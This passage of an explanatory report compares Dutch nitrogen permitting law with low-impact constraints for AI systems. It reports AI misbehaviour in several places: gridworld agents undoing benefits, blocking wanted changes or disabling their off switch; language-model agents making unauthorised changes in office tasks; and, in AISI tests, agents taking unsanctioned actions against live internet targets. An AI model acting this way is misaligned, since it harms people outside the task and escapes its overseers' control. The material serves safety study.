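Both mechanisms exist, and one preceded a disaster. These cases don't show how common either mechanism is, because Macondo is famous for its spill and Muskrat Falls for its controversy. MMS and its predecessors oversaw thousands of deepwater wells that never had a comparable blowout, and many study areas presumably have the right boundaries. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to sample excluded projects at random and examine their effects on their surroundings. They would first need a list of exclusions, which most agencies don't keep.

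## A strict limit in force: nitrogen and protected habitats in the Netherlands

The officials who approved the Macondo well and the Muskrat Falls dam could legally have done so even if their assessments had predicted serious harm. By contrast, Article 6(3) of the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive forbids officials to approve a project until they have made sure it won't damage the integrity of a protected nature site.

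Since 2019 Dutch courts have applied this rule strictly to nitrogen, which drifts onto heaths and bogs in tiny amounts from almost every farm, road and building site in the country. This rule is closer to a low-impact clause than the others described so far, because people have to obey it and can't satisfy it with a report. The Dutch example is still a single case, from a small country with a lot of livestock.

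### No reasonable scientific doubt

An authority applies Article 6(3) in two steps. It first asks whether a project is likely to affect a protected site significantly, alone or in combination with other projects. If it can't rule that out, the project needs an appropriate assessment, a study of the consequences for the habitats and species that the site exists to protect. The authority may then approve the project only if it is certain that the project won't harm the site.

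In the 2004 *Waddenzee* case, the EU's Court of Justice explained how certain authorities must be before they approve a project. The case concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a shallow tidal area off the Dutch coast. Fishermen had worked there for years under annual licences, but the court treated each new licence as a project that needed its own check. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, authorities may approve a project only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harmful effects, and must refuse if in doubt. Assessors must also use the best scientific knowledge to identify every aspect of a project that could affect the site's conservation objectives, according to the passage reproduced by the legal database vLex.

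Doubt about harm therefore counts against the developer. If the fen near the invented quarry were a protected site and a geologist suspected a fissure, the authority would have to refuse the quarry until somebody settled the question, but it could approve the quarry if nobody suspected one. Article 6(3) covers any way a project might harm a listed habitat, provided that somebody thinks of it. It doesn't protect anything outside the list.

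The rule also makes it harder to dismiss an effect as too small to matter. A planned road near Galway in Ireland would have destroyed about 1.5 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat that covered some 270 hectares of the protected site. According to CMS's *ECJ Provides Guidance on Interpretation of 'Adverse Effect on Safe Integrity'*, the court held in 2013 that a project harms a site's integrity if it could prevent the long-term survival of the features for which the site was protected. Permanently losing about half a percent of such a habitat could meet that test. Many of the consultants in the earlier reviews would probably have rated the loss as minor.

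Under Article 6(4) of the Habitats Directive, governments can still approve a harmful project if there is no alternative, it serves an imperative public interest, and they compensate for the damage. A motorway might meet these conditions, but a dairy farmer's new barn almost certainly wouldn't.

### One barn in moles

Ammonia from manure and nitrogen oxides from engines settle on the land and fertilise it. Grasses then crowd out the heather, and the soil becomes acidic and loses calcium, which ecologists have linked to brittle eggshells in forest birds. Farming and horticulture produced 91 percent of Dutch ammonia emissions in 2022, according to *Dutch Farmers*, the Indian newspaper eSakal's account of the conflict.

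Ecologists have estimated a critical load for each type of habitat. The Dutch government announcement *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) defines this as the level of nitrogen deposits above which nature is at risk of damage. Deposits exceed that level on roughly 70 percent of the nitrogen-sensitive land in Dutch protected sites.

Dutch officials measure nitrogen deposition in moles per hectare a year, and a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams. Suppose a farmer wants to build a barn near a heath with a critical load of 1,000 moles (14 kilograms). The heath already receives 1,600 moles. The barn would add 0.4 moles, or 5.6 grams per hectare a year, which is about the weight of a teaspoon of salt.

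That is 0.04 percent of the critical load, and no ecologist could detect its effect by studying the heath. But the heath receives 600 moles more than that load, and 1,500 sources of 0.4 moles each would account for the whole excess. This is the same problem as the six plants on the river, with many more sources. Because the authority has to consider the barn together with all the other sources, it cannot easily be certain that another 0.4 moles will do no harm. A rule against harm therefore becomes close to a ban on any addition when the heath is already overloaded.

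### Permits against future reductions

The Dutch government tried to avoid this in July 2015 with a national program known by its Dutch initials, PAS. Officials assessed more than a hundred protected sites together. They expected deposits to fall as farmers adopted cleaner barns, and they planned work to restore the habitats. They let new projects use part of the expected reduction before it happened. A project that added more than 1 mole needed a permit. For one that added between 0.05 and 1 mole, the owner generally only had to notify the authorities. The farmer with the 0.4-mole barn would have sent in a form and started building.

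In some respects this was the regional assessment that Duinker and Greig had wanted for Canada, with a single model, a known total and a share for each new project. Its weakness was that it allocated reductions in deposits before they had happened. Suppose officials expected existing deposits on the heath to fall by 60 moles over six years, from 1,600, and allowed new barns to add 30. If the forecast was right, the total would fall to 1,570 moles. If existing deposits fell by only 20, the total would rise to 1,610, because the barns would already have been built.

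Environmental groups challenged the permits, and the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, asked the EU court for guidance. In November 2018 the EU court answered that a country may assess many projects through one program but may not count the benefits of future measures that are still uncertain at the time of the assessment. It added that a country has only limited room to allow activities that might worsen a habitat already in poor condition.

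On 29 May 2019 the Council of State ruled that the PAS failed this test and could no longer support any permit. Pascoe (2026), in *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels*, describes the result as gridlock in farming and construction. A rough but widely repeated estimate is that about 18,000 projects stalled. It covers projects whose permission the ruling put in doubt, many of which presumably went ahead later after a new calculation. The farmers who had only sent in a notification had no valid permission for their barns.

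### Harmless projects stopped with the rest

Builders reasonably complained that diggers and lorries emit nitrogen at a site for only a year or two, and that the country was short of homes. In July 2021 parliament exempted the construction phase of all projects from the nitrogen test. The government argued that these emissions were small and temporary, and that its wider package of measures would more than offset them.

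The Council of State struck down the exemption on 2 November 2022 because most of those measures were not yet certain, much the same reason as in 2019. The case concerned Porthos, a project to pipe carbon dioxide from Rotterdam's industry to an empty gas field under the North Sea. In August 2023 the court let Porthos proceed. It accepted a study of that project alone, which found that its small, temporary nitrogen deposits would not harm the protected sites.

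Porthos is good evidence that a strict limit can delay projects that turn out to be harmless, including one meant to help the environment. It also shows that developers could still build if they proved their case. So does a plan for about 1,000 homes in Rijswijk, which passed a later and stricter test. The burden is much heavier for a builder of ten houses than for a port, because the study may cost nearly as much and the profit is smaller. No published count separates the harmless projects from the rest, so it isn't clear how many of the 18,000 were like Porthos.

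The distinction is hard to draw on a heath that already receives too much nitrogen. Ecologists can fairly tell builders that almost everyone who adds nitrogen could call their own share small, but builders can reply that blocking the newest source does nothing about the 1,600 moles already being deposited.

Another problem is that officials were deciding permits on differences that their model could calculate but not reliably predict. Since 2019 the Dutch rule has in practice covered any increase that the official model puts at 0.005 moles or more per hectare a year. That is 0.07 grams, about the weight of three grains of rice. Metro's *Kabinet* (2026) reports that the threshold is so low that a project with any emissions practically always needs a permit, and even events with low emissions can't go ahead. In 2020 an official advisory committee found the model sound for national estimates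 but unsuitable for the local detail that permits required.

Since 2022 the model has also left out a project's deposits beyond 25 kilometres, because the calculation becomes too unreliable at that distance. Even this strict rule therefore covers a deposit weighing as little as three grains of rice on a nearby heath, but nothing that the same project deposits beyond that limit.

### Buying room from someone else

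If a project may not add nitrogen, its owner can pay somebody else to emit less. Suppose a neighbour who is giving up farming has been depositing 1 mole on the same part of the heath. Provinces have typically let a buyer use only 70 percent of what the seller gives up, here 0.7 moles. The farmer needs 0.4, so the barn can go ahead, and on paper the heath ends up with 0.6 moles less than before.

A trade in nitrogen rights developed quickly. Schiphol airport, for instance, acquired the rights of several farms as part of its bid for a nature permit. But a sale's effect on the heath depends on what the seller would have done without it. If the neighbour was going to retire anyway, deposition would have fallen by the whole mole, and the sale puts 0.4 of it back. Many farms also hold permits for more animals than they keep. Giving up the right to 50 cows that a farm never kept takes no nitrogen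 off the heath, so provinces have tried to exclude unused capacity.

An owner can also offset a project against earlier activity on the same site. Suppose the farmer replaces an old barn that deposits 2 moles with a larger, cleaner one that also deposits 2. From January 2021 this needed no permit, because the Council of State counted only the difference between the barns, which was zero. On 18 December 2024 it ruled that an owner may no longer subtract the old barn's deposits at the first screening, so the new barn counts as 2 moles and needs a permit. The rulings also covered changes made since the start of 2020, but those owners have until 2030 to put their permits in order.

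Gemeente.nu's *Ook bij bestemmingsplannen verandert de aanpak van intern salderen* explains how the Council extended this approach to municipal land-use plans. Planners may still subtract the old activity in the full assessment if the reduction is certain and there is a legal guarantee that the old activity will change or stop. They must also explain why the reduction is not already needed to protect or restore nature, a condition lawyers call additionality.

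On the imaginary heath, additionality is by far the hardest condition to meet. Deposition has to fall by 600 moles, and the 2 moles from the old barn should be part of that reduction anyway. The farmer can reuse them only if the authorities have other credible plans for achieving the full 600. A municipality doesn't have to work this out from scratch, but it must check that no public plan for the site already relies on the reduction. The planners in Rijswijk showed this for their 1,000 homes.

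Trading permits allowed some projects to go ahead. It also gave permit owners an incentive to claim credit for reductions that would have happened anyway or existed only on paper, and the court has spent several years ruling out such claims. The Dutch record suggests that anyone who sets a net limit should expect disputes about the baseline used to calculate offsets.

### The search for a minimum value

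Exemptions have kept returning in new forms. The PAS exempted deposits below 1 mole, and the building industry had an exemption for construction. Now the government wants to raise the calculation threshold so that owners can ignore small deposits. The owner of the 0.4-mole barn could ignore its deposit only if the threshold were above 0.4 mole.

| Rule | Lowest deposit that counts (moles per hectare a year) | Barn adding 0.4 moles |
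|---|---|---|
| PAS, 2015–2019 | 0.05 for a notification, 1 for a permit | Notify and build |
| Dutch practice since 2019 | 0.005 | Offset it or prove that it does no harm |
| Dutch proposal of 2025 | 1 | Build without a permit |
| German practice | About 21 | Build without further study of nitrogen |

The German threshold is 0.3 kilograms of nitrogen, which Germany's highest administrative court has accepted on the grounds that nobody can attribute a smaller deposit to a particular source. It is more than 4,000 times the Dutch threshold, although both countries apply the same directive. Darroch (2026), in *Van Essen dismisses farmers’ alternative nitrogen emissions plan*, reports that in October four farm organisations asked for a German-style system, with protective zones of 250 metres instead of 500 or 1,000. The agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, replied that it would lead to legal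 challenges.

The political pressure has been intense. In October 2019 about 2,200 tractors set out for The Hague and caused more than 1,000 kilometres of traffic jams, according to eSakal. A new farmers' party came first in all twelve provinces in the March 2023 elections, though its support had faded by the 2025 general election. *Nieuwe poging snelle invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (Tiekstra, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two other parties demanded that the minister introduce a minimum value without further delay.

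The cabinet now plans to introduce one on 1 July 2027, half a year earlier than it had intended. Before that can happen, its targets and measures must be finally adopted, and there must be formal rules for the zones around nature areas and for preventing regional increases in deposits. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that Van Essen also wants a safeguard against approving many small projects one after another. That is sensible, since 50 barns at 0.4 moles each would add 20 moles to the heath without any of them needing a permit.

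Van Essen expects these conditions to deal with the legal risks, but legal experts quoted in the same report fear that a judge will reject the higher threshold as quickly as the Council of State rejected the exemption for notified farms. Their worry seems well founded, because the plan again relies partly on reductions that haven't happened yet. This time, however, the government has to adopt the measures before it opens the exemption. The scientific argument for ignoring 0.4 moles is also better than it was in 2015, because the model can't reliably distinguish such a deposit from zero. But the total deposit from a thousand barns may still be large, even if the figure for each barn is unreliable.

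Something similar happened in England with water pollution. After the EU court's ruling on the Dutch program, the government's adviser Natural England warned that new homes near certain polluted rivers and estuaries must not add any nitrogen or phosphorus overall, a requirement planners call nutrient neutrality. Developers began buying credits from landowners who created wetlands or took fields out of farming, and the building industry estimated that the rule was holding up more than 100,000 homes. Builders mainly argued that new houses produce a tiny share of the pollution compared with farms and sewage works.

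The British government tried to relax the rule in 2023, but the House of Lords voted the change down. Under a 2025 planning act, developers in some areas will be able to build if they pay a levy, which Natural England will use to improve the protected site. This looks rather like the PAS, because the houses may be built before the site improves. Natural England observed in an earlier report that projects seldom threaten major harm to protected sites, and that its advisers more often judge small effects. Pressure for exemptions is therefore likely to last, because most developers stopped by the rule can truthfully say their effect is small.

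### Acting on the total

The strict limit made the government deal with the total amount of nitrogen. *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that under the cabinet's bill, sent to parliament on 3 November 2026, farmers must cut their nitrogen emissions by 42 to 46 percent from 2019 levels by 2035, and industry and transport by 50 percent. The cabinet has set aside €20 billion. It expects to draw zones around roughly 100 sensitive areas, and farmers inside the zones will have to keep fewer animals per hectare, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Kabinet haalt Nederland van het stikstofslot met investering van 20 miljard*.

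A government of any party would have been unlikely to propose this if it could have kept issuing permits. None of the regional assessments described earlier, which nobody had to follow, led to anything comparable. Until the nitrogen total falls, the authorities can't safely approve houses and roads, which voters want for reasons unrelated to protecting habitats. Novak reports in *Holandská vláda predstavila nový zákon o dusíku, farmári ho kritizujú* that the builders' association welcomed the bill for making room to build homes and roads again.

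The limit's effect on the heaths so far is less impressive. eSakal reports that farm ammonia emissions have fallen by about 18 percent since 2019. Dutch ammonia emissions had already dropped by well over half since 1990, mainly under older rules on manure, so some of the recent fall would probably have happened anyway. The directive had been in force for about 25 years before the 2019 ruling, and for most of that time officials kept approving projects, until environmental groups took them to court.

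The government's environmental assessment agency, PBL, published its analysis of the package in September. Blik op Nieuws' *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* reports that PBL thinks the farm target is within reach if far-reaching reforms succeed, though some farms won't be able to afford the changes. Even then, PBL expects deposits to exceed the critical load on more than half of the sensitive protected area in 2035. The excess would be much smaller than today, but the nitrogen figures alone would not be enough to rule out further decline.

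PBL argues that nitrogen is only part of the ecological trouble. Many sites are also too dry, because farmers and water managers keep the groundwater low in the surrounding land. With the money available, the government could potentially solve that problem for more than two thirds of the plant and animal species in the protected areas. PBL concludes that permits will become easier to obtain only if authorities can show, site by site, that such measures are enough to prevent decline. The state's lawyers also expect permits to return area by area, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Landsadvocaat*. For seven years the legal argument has been largely about nitrogen, the one pressure that a model could express in moles, although blocking ditches to keep water in the ground might have helped some of these habitats more.

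The bill also replaces the government's current legal targets, which depend on how much protected land is below the critical load, with limits on what each sector emits. Nieuwe Oogst's *Nieuwe wet verlegt koers in stikstofaanpak* (2026) calls the change fundamental. Farmers can control their emissions but not where the wind carries them, so the new targets are fairer to them and easier to check. But the country could meet these targets while a particular bog still receives too much nitrogen. Greenpeace won a court order against the state over nitrogen in 2025 and accuses the government of ignoring it.

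Most of the 1,600 moles on the imaginary heath come from existing farms and roads, and Article 6(3) applies only to new projects. Another part of the directive obliges governments to prevent protected sites from deteriorating, which may mean cutting back permits already granted. Wösten (2026) argues in *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State* that the authorities have issued far too many permits, above all for livestock, and cannot meet their duty to nature without withdrawing some. Wösten is an environmental lawyer with a strong view of the matter, but the Council of State has held since 2019 that ministers can, and sometimes must, intervene in existing permits. Van Essen disputes this in an appeal over Schiphol's nature permit, for which the Council scheduled a hearing on 27 October 2026.

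## Low-impact clauses for AI systems: definitions, proofs and tests

The Dutch rule limits one pollutant, but the designer of a low-impact clause needs a single number for change of every kind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed subtracting such a number from the AI system's score, so that it picks the plan with the highest value of

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well a plan does the task, such as keeping a quarry dry. R is the plan's impact, which grows as the plan moves the world further from a baseline. The weight μ (mu) sets how heavily impact counts against the plan. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u but not on R, so that success at the task can never outweigh unlimited change.

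A verifier would more naturally check a hard limit, R ≤ ε, where ε (epsilon) is the most impact the designer allows. The penalty implies such a limit if the system always chooses the highest-scoring plan. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, while any plan with R above 1/μ scores less than 0. With μ = 10, the system would never choose a plan with an impact above 0.1.

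But a designer who sets μ that high may get no work out of the system, and lowering it is risky. Suppose there are three options:

| | Task score u | Impact R | U at μ = 0.25 | U at μ = 0.19 | U at μ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.15 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 5 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With the penalty weight μ at 0.25, the system does nothing. If the designer cautiously lowers μ to 0.19, the system chooses the drastic plan, and no value of μ would make it choose the modest one. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower μ a million times without getting any action, and that the next reduction might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

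A hard limit of R ≤ 2 would select the modest plan, but the designer would have to know that an impact of 2 is safe and an impact of 5 is not. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty because hard limits are inflexible. For example, a rule against irreversible change would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs even if its owner wanted an omelette.

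### What goes into R

Like any definition of low impact, R needs a baseline, a measure of change and a predictor. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody turned the AI on. They suggest sending the "on" signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so that the AI has a small but real chance of staying off, which makes the comparison meaningful.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest measuring an AI's impact, R, by describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any particular combination of these quantities' values. Few of the quantities matter in themselves, but Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great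 power without disturbing some of them.

The measure is therefore suited to detecting catastrophes. A fen drying out would barely change Dhaka or Shanghai, so the measure could miss the loss even with a perfect predictor. The formula also works less well when there are very many combinations. Suppose that without the AI the future is spread evenly over a billion combinations, and with it over a different billion. The largest difference in probability is then one in a billion, although the two sets of futures do not overlap. The formula works better against an AI that steers the world towards one particular outcome, which is the case Armstrong and Levinstein worry about most. They mention softer versions of the formula and quite different measures, such as how much data about the future an observer would need before noticing that the AI had ever been on.

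Only predictable effects count towards R. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because the breakfast was apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins by that vote. They don't want to call this high impact, since any small thing could have swung such a close election. They point out that an AI's limitations help, because a system that has trouble predicting an outcome will give it similar probabilities whether the AI is on or off.

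The same feature is a defect when variables are omitted, because R shrinks as the predictor has less information. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a related problem. The AI calculates R with its own predictor, so changing that predictor or how it prepares the data may also change what R measures.

### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and her colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested several baselines and measures in gridworlds. These are tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square and learns by trial and error. Two of the gridworlds have a conveyor belt.

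In the first, a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Suppose the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing. The vase breaks in that world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent pays a penalty for as long as it stays intact. The agent can do best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. (Environmental offsets are meant to make up for harm, but this agent cancels a benefit.)

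In the other world, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty counts the eaten sushi as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. Such interference is harmful only when people want the change that the agent prevents, because the same incentive would also lead an agent to rescue a vase that nobody had mentioned.

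A third baseline avoids both problems in these tests. At each step, the designer compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, it is safe in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Some actions cause harm only later, as when an agent puts a vase on the belt, so the designer has to compare what would happen after each option if the agent then stayed idle.

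This stepwise baseline can miss side effects too, as Krakovna and colleagues show with the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If doing nothing means a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The stepwise baseline also moves, like the baseline on the polluted river. This matters less with a penalty, because the penalties for each step add up, but a designer who sets a hard limit on each step would also have to limit the total across steps.

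The measure of change matters as much as the baseline. One simple measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is how hard it has become to return to the baseline. If any irreversible action makes return impossible, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss of reachability over all possible states of the world. With three intact vases there are eight states, because each vase can be whole or broken, and the agent can still reach all eight. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8. The team also tried attainable utility, a measure from Turner and colleagues based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

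The table gives the results for the main combinations. A score of 1 means ideal behaviour, and 0 means the harmful behaviour that each world was built to reveal. In the third world, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box aside, or take a shorter route that pushes it into a corner from which nobody can recover it.

| World | Score with no penalty | Penalties that failed | Penalties that worked |
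|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting state as baseline | All with either inaction baseline |
| Vase | 0.98 | Most of those with "agent never acts" as baseline | All with the starting state or the stepwise baseline |
| Box | 0 | Unreachability with any baseline | Relative reachability and attainable utility with any baseline |

On the conveyor belts, the agent did well or fairly well without a penalty, and the badly designed penalties caused the harm. Some penalties also caused harm in a fourth world, where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the "agent never acts" baseline, penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable the switch. Penalties that also counted gains did not, but they can discourage changes that people want.

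These early tests are good evidence about incentives, but they cannot show how a clause handles omitted variables. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. In each world, they also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best score. That score reflected what the designers really wanted, including the safety of the vase. A designer worried about effects nobody has listed has no such score to tune against. Krakovna and colleagues did not claim a complete solution, and calculating relative reachability exactly takes too much computation in anything much larger than a gridworld.

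### A limit on the model and a limit on the world

A little mathematics shows the effect of an omitted variable. Let the state of the world be a pair (m, z), where m is everything the world model represents and z is everything else. The verifier proves that a plan changes m by at most ε (|Δm| ≤ ε).

This proof puts no limit on the change in z. Two worlds could have exactly the same behavior in m, even though the plan leaves z unchanged in one and destroys it in the other. The verifier works only with m, so it would produce the same certificate for both.

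To say anything about z, the designer has to add an assumption that ties it to m, such as

|Δz| ≤ L·|Δm|

for some known number L. Together with the proof, this gives |Δz| ≤ L·ε. The step is trivial, and all the difficulty is in L. It has to come from somewhere outside the model, such as a law of physics or a long record of measurements.

Sometimes a good L exists. Let m be the water that the hypothetical quarry's pumps remove each day, and z the flow of the spring that feeds the fen. As long as the pumping doesn't open a new drain, the spring can't lose more water to the pumps than they take out, whatever cracks the limestone has. So L is 1, and the designer can establish this without knowing about the fissure or even the spring. If the spring delivers 4,000 cubic metres a day and the clause limits pumping to 400, the spring keeps at least 3,600.

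Let z be the number of snails. Suppose 5,000 of them live on a strip of the fen that stays wet until the spring has lost 300 cubic metres a day, and then they all die. An L still exists, but it is about 17 snails per cubic metre (5,000 divided by 300). If pumping is limited to 400 cubic metres a day, the formula gives an upper bound of about 6,700 deaths, which is more than the whole population. To be sure of losing no more than 50 snails, the designer would have to limit pumping to 3 cubic metres a day, although anything below 300 would have been harmless. The designer also couldn't calculate L without first studying the snails.

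The tie can also fail completely. Suppose the system switches the pumps to a cheaper lubricant, which leaks into the fissure, poisons the fen and kills the snails. The volume of water pumped doesn't change, so Δm is zero, and L multiplied by Δm is zero for any L.

Limits based on physical quantities are more promising for pumps than for many AI systems, because a system that works by sending text moves hardly any matter or energy, yet one message can have a large effect. In one of their designs, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the AI's message from the impact calculation because otherwise the AI could say nothing useful. They acknowledge that the message may then be very dangerous.

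A designer might accept a weaker tie, one that holds for most plans, but a tie that researchers measured on ordinary plans may fail when a system searches hard for the best one. Suppose 100 pumping plans satisfy the clause, and only one of them drains the fen. A system that chose at random would drain it one time in a hundred. But the harmful plan may also be the cheapest, because the fissure carries away water that the pumps would otherwise have to lift. A system that looks for the cheapest plan will then choose it every time.

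### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a more general result of this kind. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

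Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention is scarce, which they represent by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. With invented starting values, the result could look like this:

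| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The stated objective rises throughout. The true total rises at first, which might reassure the designers, and then falls below where it started.

In the table the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem covers cases in which the unmentioned attributes can fall much further. In those cases, a robot that keeps optimising a fixed incomplete objective will eventually push true value below any given level, however low. This doesn't depend on which attributes the designers mention or which algorithm the robot uses.

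The proof assumes that the robot keeps going until it gets as close as possible to the best score on its objective, and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. It also assumes that, for any given level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This is usually due to diminishing returns, since the tenth unit of ad revenue is worth less than the first, relative to what is given up to get it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the compactness condition is necessary. Without it, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete objective forever while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

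The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. A weak system, or one that somebody switches off partway, might never leave the stage in which everyone gains. The theorem is therefore a warning about powerful systems that pursue a fixed goal for a long time.

It also gives some support to low-impact clauses. Suppose the recommender has to keep diversity at 5 and well-being at 7. The squares of revenue and engagement can then add up to at most 26, so the system does best by setting each to about 3.6. The true total rises from 18 to 19.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with such a restriction every gain in a suitably written objective is a real gain, because nothing else has changed. But the restriction also keeps the system from reaching 20, which would have required trading some well-being for revenue.

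However, the attributes this theorem treats as "unmentioned" are missing from the objective but not from the world model. The proof assumes that the robot can hold well-being at 7, which requires something in the system to register well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to require a robot to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Their result is good evidence for limiting impact on things that the system can detect but its designers left out of the goal, but it doesn't help with the fissure.

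Another remedy they examine is for a human to watch the results and rewrite the objective at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the safest policy is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before the human reacts. If it wastes nothing, and the objective always includes the attributes that matter most at the time, each short period brings an improvement. Combining the two remedies works best in theory. The human repeatedly lets the robot trade between the attributes that currently matter most and least while it holds everything else constant, and the world converges on the best possible state. This requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, though even slow change can go unrecognised, as it did at the fen.

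### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers now test for side effects in agents built from large language models. These agents read instructions in ordinary language and send emails, edit calendars or run software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports one such test, with 201 office tasks and 11 models.

The tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets in a simulated office. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with every change the agent made. For example, if a user asked the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also commented on the linked internal ticket, the comment counted as a violation.

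The agents reached the goal in 89 percent of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15 percent. About half of the runs with a violation had effects visible outside the office, such as a message to a customer. The models differed much more in violations than in success. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both completed about 88 percent of the tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

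The headline finding that 12.8 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change somewhat overstates the problem. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email when two had the same subject, and the right response was to ask. These tasks had no goal to reach, so the program counted every run as successful. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change, a failure that a test of task success alone would not detect.

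In a smaller study of 115 tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation before acting cut three models' violations by 52 to 71 percent but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. The agents ran each task only once, and whether a change was authorised is partly a matter of opinion. Three people checked a sample of changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the program's verdict matched the majority on 72 of them.

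The test measures authorisation rather than impact, so it counts a harmless extra comment as a violation but not an authorised email with terrible consequences. It is still close to a catch-all constraint, because it forbids every change except routine bookkeeping and the changes on a short list. This works because the simulated office is a closed world where the program has a complete record of the changes, so there is no z. In a real office, an agent could upset a customer or reveal a secret through an email the user had authorised, and neither would appear in a log of changed records.

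Agents also do worse in less orderly simulated worlds. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with and without hazards in the surroundings, keeping the instruction and the correct result the same. The share of tasks completed fell by 38.2 percentage points when hazards were present, and the largest loss came from instructions given by someone other than the user. The researchers measured task success, not side effects, so the result bears only indirectly on low-impact clauses. It does suggest that a good record in a simplified world is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in a world with other people in it.

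### Two incidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, agents twice went beyond the limits their testers had expected them to stay within. Both cases are examples of assumptions about a test environment that turned out to be false. Neither tested a low-impact clause, since none was in force.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The most serious attempts failed, though some actions had limited real effects.

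Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but this does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. The tasks were also close to impossible, which may have led the agents to try unusual methods.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could find and use their own tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists what went wrong: nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, the monitoring was not designed to follow the runs in real time, and the agents were more persistent than the testers had expected. AISI now recommends designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. In terms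 of the derivation above, the testers pictured the exercise mainly as the practice network, and the people outside it were part of z.

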